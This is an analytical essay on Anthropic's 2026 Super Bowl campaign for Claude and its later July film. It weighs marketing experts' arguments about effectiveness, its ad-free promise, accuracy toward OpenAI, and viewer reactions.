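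Kimberly Whitler, a marketing professor at the University of Virginia, objects to judging commercials by viewers' ratings. Most ratings measure how likeable a commercial is, she said in *From AI to Americana* (Mitchell, 2026), and a likeable commercial doesn't necessarily do its job. She and two students reviewed 602 commercials from 11 Super Bowls and found that using animals, particularly as the main characters, was strongly related to high ratings. Whitler thought Claude's commercial worked because it advertised a benefit people want, "search without ads".

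System1, which sells viewer testing, concedes part of this. Its Star Rating is meant to reflect long-term brand building, and a newcomer may reasonably care more about getting people to search or sign up the next day. EDO's data suggest Claude's spots did quite well on searches.

However, Whitler also expects a commercial to deliver a "coherent and compelling message", and many viewers found this one confusing. Sammi Scharninghausen, an analyst at iSpot, told Adweek that the ads had stoked conversation and controversy online but tested badly with the general public, who were unsure of the message. Adpulp's *AI permeates the Adver Bowl* quotes her comment.

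### The case for the strategy

Mark Ritson, a marketing columnist, called the campaign "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*. Pulsar paraphrased Ritson as saying that the films gave Claude a real difference from its rivals in a business where companies mostly talk about test scores.

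Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, made the case at more length in Prof G Media's *The AI branding wars intensify*. He teaches students to look for a claim that sets a brand apart, matters to customers and can be sustained. Having no ads clearly set Claude apart from ChatGPT. He argued that this mattered to customers because therapy is the most common use of AI, and he imagined ChatGPT recommending the antidepressant Lexapro to someone who seemed depressed.

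He gave no source for ranking therapy as the top use, and OpenAI had said it would keep ads away from conversations about mental health. But his argument depends only on many people confiding in chatbots, and Anthropic's own analysis of conversations with Claude supports that.

Galloway said that OpenAI could not easily refute Anthropic's claim because OpenAI was already counting on ad-supported products for growth. It could have matched the promise only by abandoning a business it had just announced. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think the strategy was more than a good joke. But the argument applies only to OpenAI, since any other company whose chatbot had no ads could have made the same promise.

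TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad campaign* (2026) treated the promise to keep Claude ad-free as a trap for Anthropic, which could hardly introduce ads later without looking hypocritical. That risk of embarrassment is a real drawback for the company, but it also gives people some reason to believe the promise.

Galloway thought Altman then made things worse. A market leader should never mention a smaller competitor, he argued, and if anybody had asked, Altman should have called it a great ad and left it there. The advertising agency Ogilvy credited the campaign with forcing a market leader to clarify its position in public, which kept people talking long after the game. (Ogilvy described Altman as defending an ad-free ChatGPT, when he was defending the plan to put ads in it.)

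Jeff Beer, who covers advertising for Fast Company, also called the reply a mistake, but he wanted OpenAI to respond with a commercial. In Fast Company Middle East's *The new cola wars are upon us* (2026), he suggested setting one in El Paso or Brownsville, Texas, and portraying Claude as a snooty also-ran to the people's chatbot.

Altman replied within hours of the films' release, so it is hard to tell how much attention his reply added. Marketing Brew reported that PeakMetrics counted more than 69,000 mentions of Claude on X and 151,000 of ChatGPT, which is a lot for Claude, the much smaller brand. According to Prof G Media, *Violation* alone had 5 million views on X within 48 hours. Galloway claimed that the commercial had returned ten times its cost before it aired, but he gave no calculation.

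### The objections

Two experts at the Wisconsin School of Business disagreed about whether Anthropic should have attacked a rival. In the school's *The Real Super Bowl Showdown* (2026), Matt Seitz, director of its AI Hub for Business, wondered whether the commercial was "off-strategy". Anthropic sells mainly to companies and presents itself as the responsible developer, and he doubted that a possibly "mean-spirited" attack would win those customers' trust.

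Neeraj Arora, a marketing professor there, answered that a challenger has to show how it differs, and that politicians use negative advertising because people remember it. His answer explains why people would remember the commercial, but not why a corporate buyer would think better of Anthropic. Pulsar's finding that technology and business people dominated the discussion of Claude is somewhat reassuring here. Neither man had data on what corporate buyers thought.

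Another complaint is that the films attacked chatbot ads, which most viewers had never seen. Kate Rouch of OpenAI told Beer that ChatGPT had no ads yet, so the films were a complete fabrication of what its ads would be like. Forrester had pointed out that Microsoft's chatbot already carried ads, but few viewers seem to have noticed.

One complaint was that the commercials ran before viewers had seen ads in chatbots. That is fair for the in-game spot, but a warning has to come before the thing it warns about, and people know what it is like when a salesman interrupts, even if they have never seen a chatbot do it. In DePaul University's *Marketing Professor Rates Super Bowl LX Ads*, Jim Mourey thought the tone and scenarios made the target obvious. However, he was grading the films before the game, and he is not a typical viewer. Waiting a year would have made chatbot ads more familiar but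 created another problem, because by then viewers would have seen that ChatGPT's ads sit in labelled boxes.

Mourey gave the campaign an A-minus. He took marks off because the call to action could have been clearer and because Anthropic spent more time warning about competitors than showing what Claude does better. Mother had left showing Claude's strengths to the "Keep Thinking" campaign, which is reasonable if the same people see both campaigns.

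The Next Web's *Anthropic spent millions on Super Bowl ads to roast OpenAI* called it a bit absurd to spend Super Bowl money explaining why a chatbot won't show ads. Galloway noticed a similar irony across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity together spent more than $330 million on broadcast television ads for their AI products in 2025, while presenting themselves as skeptical of advertising as a business.

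This is the weakest of the objections. Anthropic had never said that advertising was wrong everywhere, and an ad between plays in a football game doesn't interrupt someone who is asking for advice. Mother explained in its Clio entry that it chose the Super Bowl as the one occasion when people watch ads willingly, and Whitler says much the same about the game.

TBPN Digest accused Anthropic of disparaging every chatbot that carries ads, however carefully a company handles them. The commercials could in principle hurt Claude too, if they made viewers trust chatbots less in general. In the most hopeful reply, Beer argues that a good public rivalry can help both sides. During the cola wars, Pepsi's market share rose from 20% to more than 30% while Coca-Cola kept its lead. Soda's share of everything Americans drank rose from 12.4% in 1970 to 22.4% in 1985.

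The comparison with Pepsi is limited because Pepsi told people that its cola tasted better, while Anthropic suggested that rival chatbots would betray their users. Advertising was also surely not the only reason Americans drank more soda. Meltwater found that nearly half of the online mentions of AI commercials during the game were negative, but that figure covers all the AI commercials, and there is no sign that Anthropic's films caused the negative reaction. ChatGPT's daily use rose slightly after the game, so any new distrust did not reduce its overall use.

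The most serious criticism is that Anthropic described a competitor inaccurately. The Next Web argued that this kind of exaggeration belongs in satire, not in a product comparison, and that Anthropic had presented a real trade-off between cost and access as a simple matter of right and wrong. Rouch called the films "effective" and "funny" but "untrue".

Galloway responded, "Maybe that's true. But no one cares." He compared the films with Apple's "1984", the Super Bowl commercial that cast IBM as Big Brother and was also not strictly accurate. His argument supports the films' effectiveness but not their fairness. A better defense is that they are satire based partly on OpenAI's plans, though not on how the ads would be delivered. None of the juries' published reasons address whether the films were accurate, so the prizes are not evidence that they were.

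### "There's hope in hard questions"

In July 2026, two weeks after Cannes, Anthropic released another film by Mother, this one entirely serious. "There's hope in hard questions" opens on a house in flames, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's dark new AI ad rattles viewers online*, then shows facial recognition, laboratories and racks of computer hardware. Over these images, members of the public whom Anthropic had interviewed wonder whether they can trust AI and what it will do to their communities and schools, but the film ends hopefully.

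The film advertised a website where people could ask Anthropic their own questions. Hall (2026) explained in *Mother's new Anthropic ad* that the company promised to report what it was doing about their concerns and to admit where it fell short.

Many viewers disliked it. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* quotes YouTube comments calling it "dystopian marketing slop" and "pretty horrifying", and one commenter found "keep thinking" an odd slogan for a technology that lets people think less. Altman, who was not a neutral critic, joked that he had thought it was satire. He had laughed at Anthropic's actual satire in February.

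Other commenters found the film beautiful, and the professional reviews were not hostile. Hall called it "pretty captivating" and gave it 8 on her magazine's creative scale. In Italy, Ferri (2026) wrote in *Claude vende i dubbi sull’intelligenza artificiale* that Anthropic was brave to put people's fears on screen instead of the industry's usual talk of all-powerful technology, though according to his headline, fear had become a brand strategy.

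Mother built both campaigns on unease about AI and showed little of Claude in either. In February the threat came from a competitor, and Anthropic could rule it out for its own product with a one-sentence promise. In July the threat was AI itself, which Anthropic makes, and the company could offer only to listen and report back. A company that warns about a danger it helps create invites mockery, even if it is sincere.

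The February films also each had one idea and a punchline, while the July film raised many worries and resolved none of them. This fits what the juries praised, especially Sjoenell's point about turning the leader's announcement against it. Mother could not do this in the July film because it had no opponent.

The comparison can't show why the earlier films won. The major juries had finished judging for the year before the July film came out, and a selection of YouTube comments doesn't measure public opinion as a survey would. Viewers in February had also been uncomfortable and often confused, so the public did not simply love the earlier films and hate the later one.
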